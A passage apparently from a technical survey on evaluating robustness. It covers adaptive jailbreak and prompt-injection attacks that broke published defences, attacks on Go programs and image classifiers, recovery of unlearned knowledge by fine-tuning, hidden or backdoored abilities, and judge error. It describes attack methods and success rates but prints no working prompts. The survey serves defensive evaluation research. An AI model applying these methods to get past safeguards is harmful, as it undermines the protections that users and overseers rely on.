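The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, and an adaptive attacker chooses attacks differently. Suppose a prompt involves ten yes-or-no choices of style, and only one of the 1,024 combinations defeats the model. A test of 300 random combinations would miss it about 75% of the time. But if the model's answers show whether each change brings the attacker closer, the attacker can start with any combination, change one choice at a time, keep the changes that help, and find the working combination in at most 11 attempts. The 1% limit from the random test doesn't apply to this attacker, even though the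 model is the same.

One genuine success within the threat model refutes the claim that no allowed attack works, while a failed search supports it only to the extent that the search would have found a working attack. Let *r* be the developer's initial probability that no such attack exists, and let *s* be the probability that the search finds one if it does. After a search with no successes,

$$P(\text{no attack works}) = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)(1-s)}$$

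If the probability that a system is robust, *r*, is 50% before testing, a search that finds no successful attacks raises it. The size of the increase depends on *s*, the probability that the search would find a successful attack if the system were not robust. The probability of robustness rises to 91% if *s* is 90%, but to 53% if *s* is 10%. A developer rarely knows *s*, and measuring it requires separate tests of the search itself.

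### Distortions that training did not include

An early attempt to test image classifiers against new attack families was OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019). It recommends three steps:

1. Test the network on varied distortions unlike those used in training, such as warping the image or adding fog.
2. Use a wide range of distortion sizes, and choose the range by attacking strongly defended networks.
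3. Compare the result with that of a network trained against the same distortion.

Choosing dissimilar distortions matters because some attacks that look different give almost the same information. OpenAI found this for the two standard limits on distortion, which cap either the largest change to any pixel or the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Training a network under one limit and testing it under the other is therefore a weak held-out test. Testing a wide range of distortion sizes also matters, because too narrow a range can reverse the ranking of two defences.

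The third step produces a score called UAR, for unforeseen attack robustness. It averages accuracy over several distortion sizes and divides by the average accuracy of networks trained against that distortion:

$$\mathrm{UAR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average accuracy of the tested network}}{\text{average accuracy of networks trained on the distortion}}$$

A UAR near 100 means the network does about as well as if its developer had known about the attack. The accompanying paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), gives reference accuracies for six sizes of fog, which range from 85.8% to 64.7% and average 74.9%. A network that averaged 30% accuracy on the same images would have a UAR of 40.

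Training against one distortion sometimes made a network weaker against another. OpenAI trained networks against an attack that limits the change to each pixel. As that limit was raised, the networks at first became more robust to both this attack and one that limits the total change across all pixels. As it was raised further, accuracy under the training attack stayed about the same, but accuracy under the other attack fell.

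The paper also reports results for networks trained against warping. As the amount of warping in training increased from 2 to 8 on the paper's scale, the UAR against warping rose from 68 to 91, while the UAR against per-pixel changes fell from 37 to 31. None of the networks trained against both attacks together reached even 68 against warping. Adding an attack to the training set can therefore reduce robustness to attacks already in it.

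Later defences generalise better, although mostly to changes that people can hardly see. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports a best accuracy of 71.6% across unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, and says that researchers still understand little about which other attacks a given defence can withstand.

### New attackers against defended Go programs

The board game Go is a cleaner test of whether a defence works against new attackers, because the rules limit what the attacker can do and a win is easy to recognise. The best programs also play far better than any human, so weak average performance can't explain their failures.

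Researchers found a "cyclic" attack that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and similar systems. The attacker gets the program to form a ring of stones, which the program misjudges and then loses. Human amateurs can easily learn to defend against this. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) later tested three ways to protect KataGo or a similar system.

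Each defended program faced a new opponent trained against a frozen copy of it. The opponent could query the program's neural network but not see its parameters or gradients. The "visits" in the table measure how much the defended program searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | New attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
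| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network design | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

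For the first defence, KataGo's developer started a small share of training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues continued training that attacker against the defended program, its win rate rose to 92%. This extra training took 8% as much computing power as the defence, and the new strategy was a slight variant of the old one. The "gift" attack was a new kind of attack that tricks the program into giving away two stones. KataGo's developer then added positions from newer attacks, including the gift attack, to the training, but another cyclic attacker still won more than half its games against the May 2024 version.

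The second defence comes closest to adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues describe it. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained the program until it beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program. The program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, so the training results suggested that the defence worked.

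The last attacker in the series nevertheless won 90% of games in one test, and still won 42% when the program searched much more. Training it took 26% as much computing power as training the program. A separately trained attacker needed less than 5%, but its win rate fell sharply when the program searched more. The defence therefore gave partial protection. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended program, while the separately trained one won 4% against the defended program.

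Some attackers in the series performed poorly, which made the fifth, sixth and eighth versions of the program look robust. The last attacker beat those versions too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that those versions were no more robust than the final version.

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The cyclic attack still worked, so the old design was not the cause of the vulnerability.

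Protecting the program against any fixed attack took little computing power, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find varied attacks using less computing power. Their nine rounds did not come close to that.

### Adaptive attacks on language models

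In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates above 90% for most of the defences. The original evaluations had found rates near zero for most of them.

The new attacks mostly used known ideas, but the researchers tuned them to each defence and gave them a lot of computing power. Each attack repeatedly generated inputs, scored the results and used the most promising ones to improve the next inputs. One version trained a language model by reinforcement learning, so that the model learned from its scores. Another had a language model repeatedly revise earlier attempts, as in an evolutionary search.

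| Defence | Method | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to separate data from instructions | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | Search | Above 90% |
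| PIGuard | Filters inputs | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of an agent | Search | 95% |

Only 2% of the fixed prompt injections in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against MetaSecAlign, compared with 96% for the adaptive search. Against MELON, the adaptive search reached 95% when the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked, and 76% without that knowledge.

Small changes to an attack can be enough to defeat a defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that other researchers made three modifications to an attack from the original evaluation of Circuit Breakers and broke both released models in 100% of cases. That attack alters embeddings directly, so it requires access to the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues succeeded against the same defence with ordinary text, which shows that attackers without such access could also defeat it.

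In one competition, more than 500 people attacked defended agents for $20,000 in prizes, and they broke all 40 challenges. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them. The search therefore missed attacks that people could find. This doesn't show that a typical person attacks better than the search, because it compares one search method with the combined efforts of many people.

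These results don't measure how much effort an attacker needs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with large resources, and they write that filters can still block unsophisticated attackers. They also chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence and followed different test procedures, so the rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences.

They make an exception for adversarial training that optimises attacks inside the training loop. They write that such training has made image classifiers meaningfully robust, at least within the space of attacks used for optimisation. The training-based defences they broke had instead relied on precomputed or weak attacks. Their findings are therefore strong evidence against trusting a low loss on a fixed collection of jailbreaks, but weaker evidence against the method of Mądry and colleagues. The Go experiments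 suggest that the exception has limits, because the program was still open to strategies the training had not found, even after alternating between attack and defence.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. For each defence of a small Qwen3 model, they took the most successful attack of each kind. Averaged over the defences, the best fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attacks 41.8%. On a Llama model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. The researchers tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they selected for their vulnerability, so part of the difference may come from the choice of cases.

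One study tested several defences, including MetaSecAlign. Adaptive attacks succeeded no more than 50.0% of the time against each of the three defences that did best against fixed attacks. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time. The two studies used different models and attack budgets, so a developer who reports a result against "adaptive attacks" also needs to report how strong those attacks were.

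RETA, a defence proposed by He and colleagues, trains an agent to check whether each action serves the user's task. An attacker model writes the training examples and earns a reward for strategies it has not used before. This addresses the problem of attackers repeating one successful tactic, which Liu and colleagues also saw. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against RETA, with average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models.

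This is the best evidence here that training on varied attacks can carry over to adaptive ones, but RETA's designers ran the tests themselves, and the attackers could see only the agent's behaviour, not the model's internals. Attacks on MetaSecAlign also had a low success rate in its first evaluation. RETA has passed a harder test than MetaSecAlign had at that stage, but independent attackers might still find weaknesses that the six attacks missed.

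### Telling a repair from a memorised patch

When someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can fine-tune the model to refuse it. Repeating the same jailbreak will then show improvement, whether the training fixed the underlying weakness or only taught the model to recognise one prompt. *The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem as a game between an evaluator and a trainer.

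In each round, the evaluator sends prompts to the model, and the trainer can then fine-tune on those prompts and altered copies. The theory assumes that training on one prompt protects the model against every prompt within a distance ε of it, so the evaluator does well by continuing to find prompts outside the protected area.

In a simple version, the prompts lie on a circle with a circumference of 1. The evaluator uses five evenly spaced prompts, one per round, and the trainer can make copies by moving a prompt a third of the way around the circle. The closest a copy gets to another of the evaluator's prompts is 1/15, the difference between 1/3 and 2/5. If ε is smaller than 1/15, the copies don't help, and the evaluator finds a new failure in all five rounds. If ε is slightly larger, training on a copy of one prompt also protects another, and the evaluator runs out of failures sooner.

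Real prompts don't lie on a circle, so Wang and colleagues tested the assumption about distance on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 47 jailbreak prompts and tested it on 2,999 others, generating ten responses to each. They then measured the distance from each test prompt to the nearest training prompt, using the original model's representations of the prompts.

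In all three models, refusal depended strongly on this distance, and fine-tuning gave mainly local protection. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most two percentage points, and the models refused at most one in 30 harmless requests. Neither a general loss of ability nor a habit of refusing everything can therefore explain the pattern.

The experiment used small models, only one judge model to label the responses, and 47 prompts, far fewer than a large developer would use. The statistical analysis is based on the refusal rate after fine-tuning rather than the increase over the original model, which may already have refused some kinds of prompt more often. A larger and more varied training set might protect against a much wider range of prompts.

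An evaluator checking a repair should use new prompts that differ to varying degrees from the ones the developer has seen. *PatchBench* (2026) offers a test using the most similar kind. For each repaired jailbreak, a language model writes 29 related prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful intent but change the wording, language, punctuation, capitalisation or spelling, so a patch that only recognises the original wording should fail on them. The other ten are harmless and should expose a patch that refuses anything similar.

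Passing this test rules out the crudest kind of memorisation. But the test's harmful variants stay close to the original request, where Wang and colleagues found fine-tuning most effective. A model could refuse all 19 and still comply when an attacker presents the same request very differently.

### How repeated use wears out a test

A held-out test stops being held out once its results influence the defence. This happens most obviously when a developer trains on the failures the test reveals, but using the results to choose between versions of a model has a similar effect.

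Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a defence, all with a true attack success rate of 10%, and tests each on the same 100 prompts. If the versions fail independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will have a measured rate of 5% or less. The developer keeps that version and reports its result, although the version is no more robust than the others. Testing the chosen version on a second set of prompts, used only once, would correct the error.

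Wang and colleagues describe earlier methods for keeping a held-out set reliable through repeated use. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that techniques from data privacy can keep results valid over very many queries, even when each query depends on earlier answers. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a public leaderboard that limits how far competitors can overfit to its test data. These methods help keep the estimate valid for one distribution of test cases, but they don't make that distribution resemble what a new attacker will do.

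A developer can also learn which kinds of test to expect without seeing the exact questions. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for tests of general ability. If an evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no incentive to improve on anything else. Picking tasks at random and keeping them private until the test gives the developer a reason to prepare for everything that might appear.

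Each round reveals some of the evaluator's preferences, however. Truong and colleagues consider a developer who starts with an accurate view of which tasks matter to society and then updates it after seeing the test. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, and there are *F* possible tasks, the loss in overall usefulness from the developer specialising in the test is at most

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+F}$$

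Here *B* is the largest possible difference in performance between two models on any task. The loss cannot exceed *B*, so the formula gives no useful guarantee once *kt* reaches a third of *F*. With 400 possible tasks and eight revealed per round, this happens in round 17.

Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier, because the variance of an average score over *k* tasks is roughly proportional to 1/*k*. The evaluator can also update the mix of tasks to cover gaps, for example after users report failures that the test did not predict. In simulations based on a benchmark of exam-style questions, the loss kept growing when the evaluator never updated the mix, but rose and then declined when the evaluator did.

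This model describes average performance, not the worst case, so the formula doesn't bound an attack success rate. But the same leak can affect a safety test, because a developer who sees which attack families keep appearing can train against those and neglect the rest. The damage could be worse than in a test of average ability, because an attacker can choose a neglected family. Keeping the test private helps, but Truong and colleagues point out that it also makes the results harder for outsiders to audit.

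## Checking whether an evaluation would find the worst case

To interpret a search that finds no successful attack, a developer needs an estimate of *s*, the probability that the search would have found one if one existed. Nobody has a list of the attacks a search missed, but researchers can build a system known to have a weakness and count how often the search finds it. They can also look for signs that the search broke down, or give testers more access than a real attacker would have.

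### Planting a failure: the binarization test

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built a test of this kind for image classifiers. In most classifiers, every layer except the last helps turn the image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer turns the features into a score for each label. The binarization test keeps the layers that compute the features and replaces the last one. For each test image, it has five steps:

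1. Make many randomly altered copies of the image, some with changes well inside the allowed limit and others with changes exactly at the limit.
2. Run all the copies through the network and record their features.
3. Train a new last layer with two labels, one for the original image and the mildly altered copies, and the other for the copies at the limit. If the layer can't separate the two groups perfectly, skip the image.
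4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this new classifier. Every copy at the limit is an allowed alteration that changes the label, so failures certainly exist.
5. For comparison, try about as many random alterations as the attack tried.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds a failure. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They tested the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of those evaluations failed.

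Other researchers had already broken 11 of the 13 defences, so the other two were more interesting to test. For one of them, the original attack found a planted failure on only 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues then found a bug in the evaluation code that changed how the network behaved during the attack. Fixing the bug and increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised that figure to 100%. The defence's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

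The other unbroken defence had a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attack has to change the label without triggering the detector. For such defences, the researchers run the test twice. The attack must find a planted failure that the detector accepts in one version, and one that the detector rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 26% and 63%. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

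The test score is a rough estimate of *s* for a single image. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that no allowed alteration of an image works. If an attack finds 4% of real failures, as it did with the planted ones, then finding none on that image raises the probability only to 51%. If the attack found 99% of them, the same result would raise the probability to 99%.

Planted failures may be easier or harder to find than real ones, but researchers can adjust the difficulty by making the region of failures larger or smaller. Zimmermann and colleagues tested one defence against three attacks, and its accuracy was 32.32% under the first, 8.16% under the second and 0.71% under the third. When they made the planted failures harder to find, the two weaker attacks found fewer of them, while the strongest still found one every time.

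They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. This gives the evaluator a lot of freedom, so the comparison with random alterations is essential. If random alterations do nearly as well as the attack, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong. One of the two flawed evaluations passed for this reason, since random alterations also found a failure on more than 75% of images. In the other, the attack worked, but the evaluators had mistakenly used it to push images away from the label the network predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this error because the planted classifier labels every original image correctly.

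An attack that fails the test is too weak to support a claim of robustness, though the defence might still be robust. Even an attack that passes may miss real failures. In four cases, the improved attack broke the defence but still scored below 95% on the test, which suggests that stronger attacks exist.

### Signs that a search has broken down

Some checks don't require a planted failure. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes must succeed, because it could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Zimmermann and colleagues trace this check to guidelines that Nicholas Carlini and others published in 2019. Raising the limit also can't make the best possible attack less successful. If an attack succeeds on 60% of images with changes of up to 8 per pixel but on only 45% with changes of up to 12, the true rate at 12 is at least 60%, so the search missed failures on at least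 15% of the images. More search steps shouldn't lower the success rate either, provided the attack keeps the best alteration it has found.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence whose designers reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by half the brightness scale. Such an attacker could turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than one that gives every image the same label. The reported accuracy was a clear sign that the attack had missed alterations that would have fooled the classifier.

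Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such checks into six automatic indicators for attacks that use gradients.

| Problem | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no useful gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth approximation of that part for the gradient |
| The gradient is unreliable | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over many random changes |
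| The attack returns the wrong result | The final alteration fails, but an earlier one worked | Keep the best alteration found |
| The search stops too early | The best loss is still improving in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | An alteration fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on changes | Change the loss that guides the attack |

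The first two problems are forms of gradient masking. The third is a programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for these attacks.

A stronger attack may still exist even when none of the indicators gives a warning. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can remove known kinds of bug but can't prove that a program has no bugs.

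Attacks on language models can fail in less visible ways. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the suffix search of Zou and colleagues against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with small differences in setup. The attack's success rate was 85% with one common way of formatting the conversation and 77% with another. It was 71% when they stored the model's numbers less precisely, and 47% when they left out the system message, the text that sets a model's general instructions. In a test on Llama 2, mishandling a single invisible space reduced the success rate by 28%. A developer who made such a mistake would get no error message, and the model would seem more robust than it is.

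Many of these attacks also try to make the response begin with a particular phrase of agreement. A model that would agree in different words can then look more robust than it is. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model adversarially trained against the suffix search. It was fairly resistant to other attacks that aimed for the same opening phrases, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on them much less. Because the training attack and several of the test attacks shared this reliance, R2D2's resistance to them was poor evidence of general robustness.

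### AutoAttack and the case for adaptive attacks

AutoAttack reduces the risk of a badly chosen attack by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes its label. The fourth, Square Attack, randomly alters square patches of the image and keeps the alterations that bring the model closer to an error. Square Attack needs only the model's outputs, so it can still work when the gradients are useless. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

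AutoAttack's fixed settings make results easy to compare and leave developers less room to choose a weak attack. But its collection of attacks doesn't change to suit the defence being tested. Yu and colleagues halved the measured accuracy of a dummy-label defence by designing an attack for it. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, attacks from the collection broke two other defences but failed the binarization test.

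Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 defences in 2020, including several that Zimmermann and colleagues later tested. Nearly all the original papers had used adaptive attacks, but many had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not changed it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 using only well-known tools. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence fails.

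One of the defences keeps only the largest numbers in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can then make the output jump, which makes the gradient useless. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small changes to the image and ran PGD with it. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, far below that of adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, they found that many defences that added adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone.

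Another defence compares the network's outputs before and after adding random noise to an image, and rejects the image if they differ too much. Noise changes the outputs either more or less for images altered by standard attacks than for ordinary images. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until the network's outputs matched those for an ordinary photograph with a different label. This reduced accuracy to 17%, and when they also averaged over the random noise, accuracy fell to zero.

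Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences. Later work by Nasr and colleagues weakens this conclusion slightly, since their attacker models learned automatically from each defence's responses, but the researchers still had to choose which kind of attack to use on each defence. A low success rate under adaptive attacks therefore partly reflects how well the testers understood the defence.

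### Recovering abilities that a language model hides

Researchers can plant a weakness in a language model by training it to hide something, then ask testers to find it. In one version, a "password-locked" model shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and testers must elicit the ability without the password. A backdoored model like those in *Sleeper Agents* could serve the same purpose.

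If eight of ten teams find the hidden behaviour, that suggests *s* is about 80% for that kind of flaw, although with only ten teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Testers who know a flaw exists may also search longer than they would in an ordinary evaluation, and accidental flaws may be harder or easier to find than ones researchers planted.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered 70% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could be misused. They applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model, and saved several versions of each resulting model, for a total of 65. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt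 and six that tamper with the model itself. The tampering attacks altered the model's activations or embeddings, removed some of its weights, or briefly trained it further (fine-tuning).

The table gives scores on the biology test for five of the methods. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
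| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who tested representation rerouting (the method behind Circuit Breakers) only with prompts would have concluded that it had removed nearly all of the knowledge. But for six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning raised the score by more than 25 percentage points, so the models had probably kept most of the knowledge. Some of the attacks trained the model on biology papers, which could in principle have taught it the answers again, but no fine-tuning attack used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. TAR was the only method that resisted fine-tuning well, and its models often had trouble writing fluently.

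### Whether tampering predicts what prompts can do

Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering can indicate the risk from untried prompt attacks. For each of the 65 models, they compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge for 64 of them. They repeated the comparison with an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning did at least as well for 60 models.

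They then tried to predict the success of the strongest prompt attacks from the results of other attacks. With four prompt attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77. When the four could include tampering attacks, it rose to 0.83. The predictions thus explained about 69% of the variation (the correlation squared), up from about 59%. Tampering attacks add some information, but prompt attacks alone already predict much of the result. Correlations with the institute's attack were weaker.

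These figures come from versions of one Llama model, and most of the 65 are snapshots from the same few training runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 65 unrelated models would be. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but with only nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the two methods' results.

Tampering is a realistic threat for models whose weights are public or have leaked, and for models that customers may fine-tune. Users of other models can't change the weights, but Che and colleagues argue for testing those models beyond the expected conditions too, just as engineers design buildings to hold several times their intended load. The comparison is imperfect because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, while a model that reveals knowledge after fine-tuning might never reveal it in response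 to a prompt. For representation rerouting, the best tampering score was 66%, which would greatly overstate the danger from prompts if 28% really were the most they could achieve.

Tampering is thus most useful for showing that a model still has an ability. A successful fine-tuning attack refutes a developer's claim that training removed dangerous knowledge, but not the weaker claim that no prompt will bring it out. It still gives testers a good reason to keep looking for such a prompt. If even strong tampering fails, prompts will probably fail too. This isn't guaranteed, because in five models the institute's prompt attack recovered more knowledge than fine-tuning did.

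### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A search can also miss failures because they are rare. If a model fails on 0.1% of independent attempts, 100 attempts will produce no failures about 90% of the time, while 1,000 attempts will produce at least one with a probability of 63%:

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Many evaluations make rare failures even harder to see. Beyer and colleagues point out that most turn sampling off, so a model that looks safe in them may still sometimes produce harmful responses once deployed.

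*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small tests to predict how risk grows when a model handles many more queries. The forecasts rely on each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to it. This probability can be informative even when the behaviour never appears in a test. For one exact response, a developer can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens. A response of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a probability of about one in a million. If the behaviour can take many forms, the probability of a single response is only a lower bound on the elicitation probability.

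The forecast then extends the pattern among the riskiest test queries using extreme-value statistics, which describe the largest of many random draws. In a simplified example, a developer measures 1,000 queries and finds this pattern:

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability is above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the developer sends each of the 1,000 queries once, it has less than a 0.2% chance of seeing the behaviour. But if the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million queries will have an elicitation probability of about 10%. The chance of at least one failure among those million queries is then about 82%.

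The forecast's accuracy depends heavily on whether the pattern continues beyond the tested range. Suppose that, past that range, the elicitation probability only triples with each tenfold increase in rarity, instead of rising tenfold. The riskiest of a million queries would then have an elicitation probability of about 0.27%, and the first forecast would be about 37 times too high. If the probabilities rose faster than expected, the forecast would be too low. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests testing the curve's fit for each forecast and adding uncertainty estimates.

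The test queries also have to resemble those the model will receive in use. The paper suggests taking them from past usage or a small trial release. A developer could then track the highest elicitation probability after release and update the forecast as queries arrive. The forecasts also depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use, which it might not do if it can tell that it is being tested.

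The forecast doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the riskiest query. The paper treats searching for bad behaviour as a separate approach, with different assumptions about what carries over to real use. A forecast from ordinary queries is most useful for estimating accidents and low-effort misuse.

### Risk as a function of computing power

A fixed number of attempts can make attacks of very different cost look alike. *Risk Under Pressure* therefore plots the success rate against the computation that an attack uses. For a model with *N* parameters, processing *L* tokens takes about

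$$2NL$$

basic arithmetic operations. Processing 100 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model thus takes about 1.4 trillion operations. One step of the suffix search tests 128 candidates and computes a gradient, which comes to roughly 180 trillion operations. Generating one response of 250 tokens to a ready-made jailbreak template takes about 3.5 trillion. Ten steps of the suffix search and ten template prompts are therefore very different amounts of effort.

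The study summarises each curve by the average computation an attack needs to succeed on half of the harmful requests. The table gives this figure in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. The first three rows show Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, at successive stages of training.

| Model | Suffix search | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 after training on example answers | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
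| Tulu 3 after training on preferences | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

Later training made Tulu 3 easier to break with every attack. The Qwen3 results are more directly relevant to adversarial training because the extra safety training used adversarial prompts in natural language. This training made the model harder to break with PAIR and the templates, which also rely mostly on natural language, but it made the suffix search much more successful. The paper attributes this to the difference between the training prompts and the suffix search's strings. Protection also varied by type of harm. With templates, the effort needed to reach 50% success on the safety-trained model differed by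 a factor of about five between categories.

"Not reached" means only that the attack did not reach 50% in ten steps. Ten is very few, since Beyer and colleagues give 500 as the default for the suffix search. None of the three attacks was adapted to a defence. The reported compute totals also seem to leave out much of the judging, which would matter most when comparing attacks that use little compute. By the study's formula, a single check by its 8-billion-parameter judge takes about 29 trillion operations for a 1,800-token input, yet the smallest model's reported total under the template attack is 8.2 trillion.

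An attack's success rate can level off before the attack has found the model's worst case. The success rate of suffixes optimised on a small Qwen model and used against a larger one rose quickly, then levelled off at about 15%. More computation on the small model would probably have added little, but a different attack could have succeeded more often. If the success rate is still rising when the computing budget runs out, the developer knows that the reported rate is too low.

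### How judge errors change the success rate

Even a perfect search gives a misleading result if the judge scores the responses wrongly. Let *v* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then

$$m = v\,t + (1-v)\,f$$

If the true success rate is 5%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 9.25%, nearly twice the true one. If the true rate is 60%, and the judge recognises only half of the successes and never counts a failure as a success, the measured rate is 30%.

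False positives add up when an attack gets many attempts. Beyer and colleagues note that PAIR can use up to 60 responses per request. If all 60 are used, *f* is 1% and errors are independent, the judge would wrongly report at least one success on 45% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

A developer could estimate *t* and *f* from human-labelled responses, then solve the equation for *v*. But both rates can change from one model or attack to the next. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses and found that the gap between the attack success rates measured with each varied by up to 25% between attacks and up to 24% between models. The four models in one comparison were all versions of the same Mistral model. Beyer and colleagues also cite a finding that judges wrongly flag responses from Circuit Breakers models more often than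 those from ordinary models. A defence can therefore change the measured rate by changing the style of the responses, even if they are harmful just as often.

Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check a small sample of the judge's decisions, such as 100, for every new attack or defence. This would catch large errors but isn't enough for attacks with many attempts. If the judge makes no mistakes on 100 failed attacks, *f* could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, 60 attempts per request would produce a false success on 84% of requests. For attacks with this many attempts, people need to check the reported successes.

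Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They attacked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with I-GCG, an improved suffix search, and scored the results in several ways with three judge models.

| Scoring method | Qwen 3.5 judge | Ministral 3 judge | Gemma 4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
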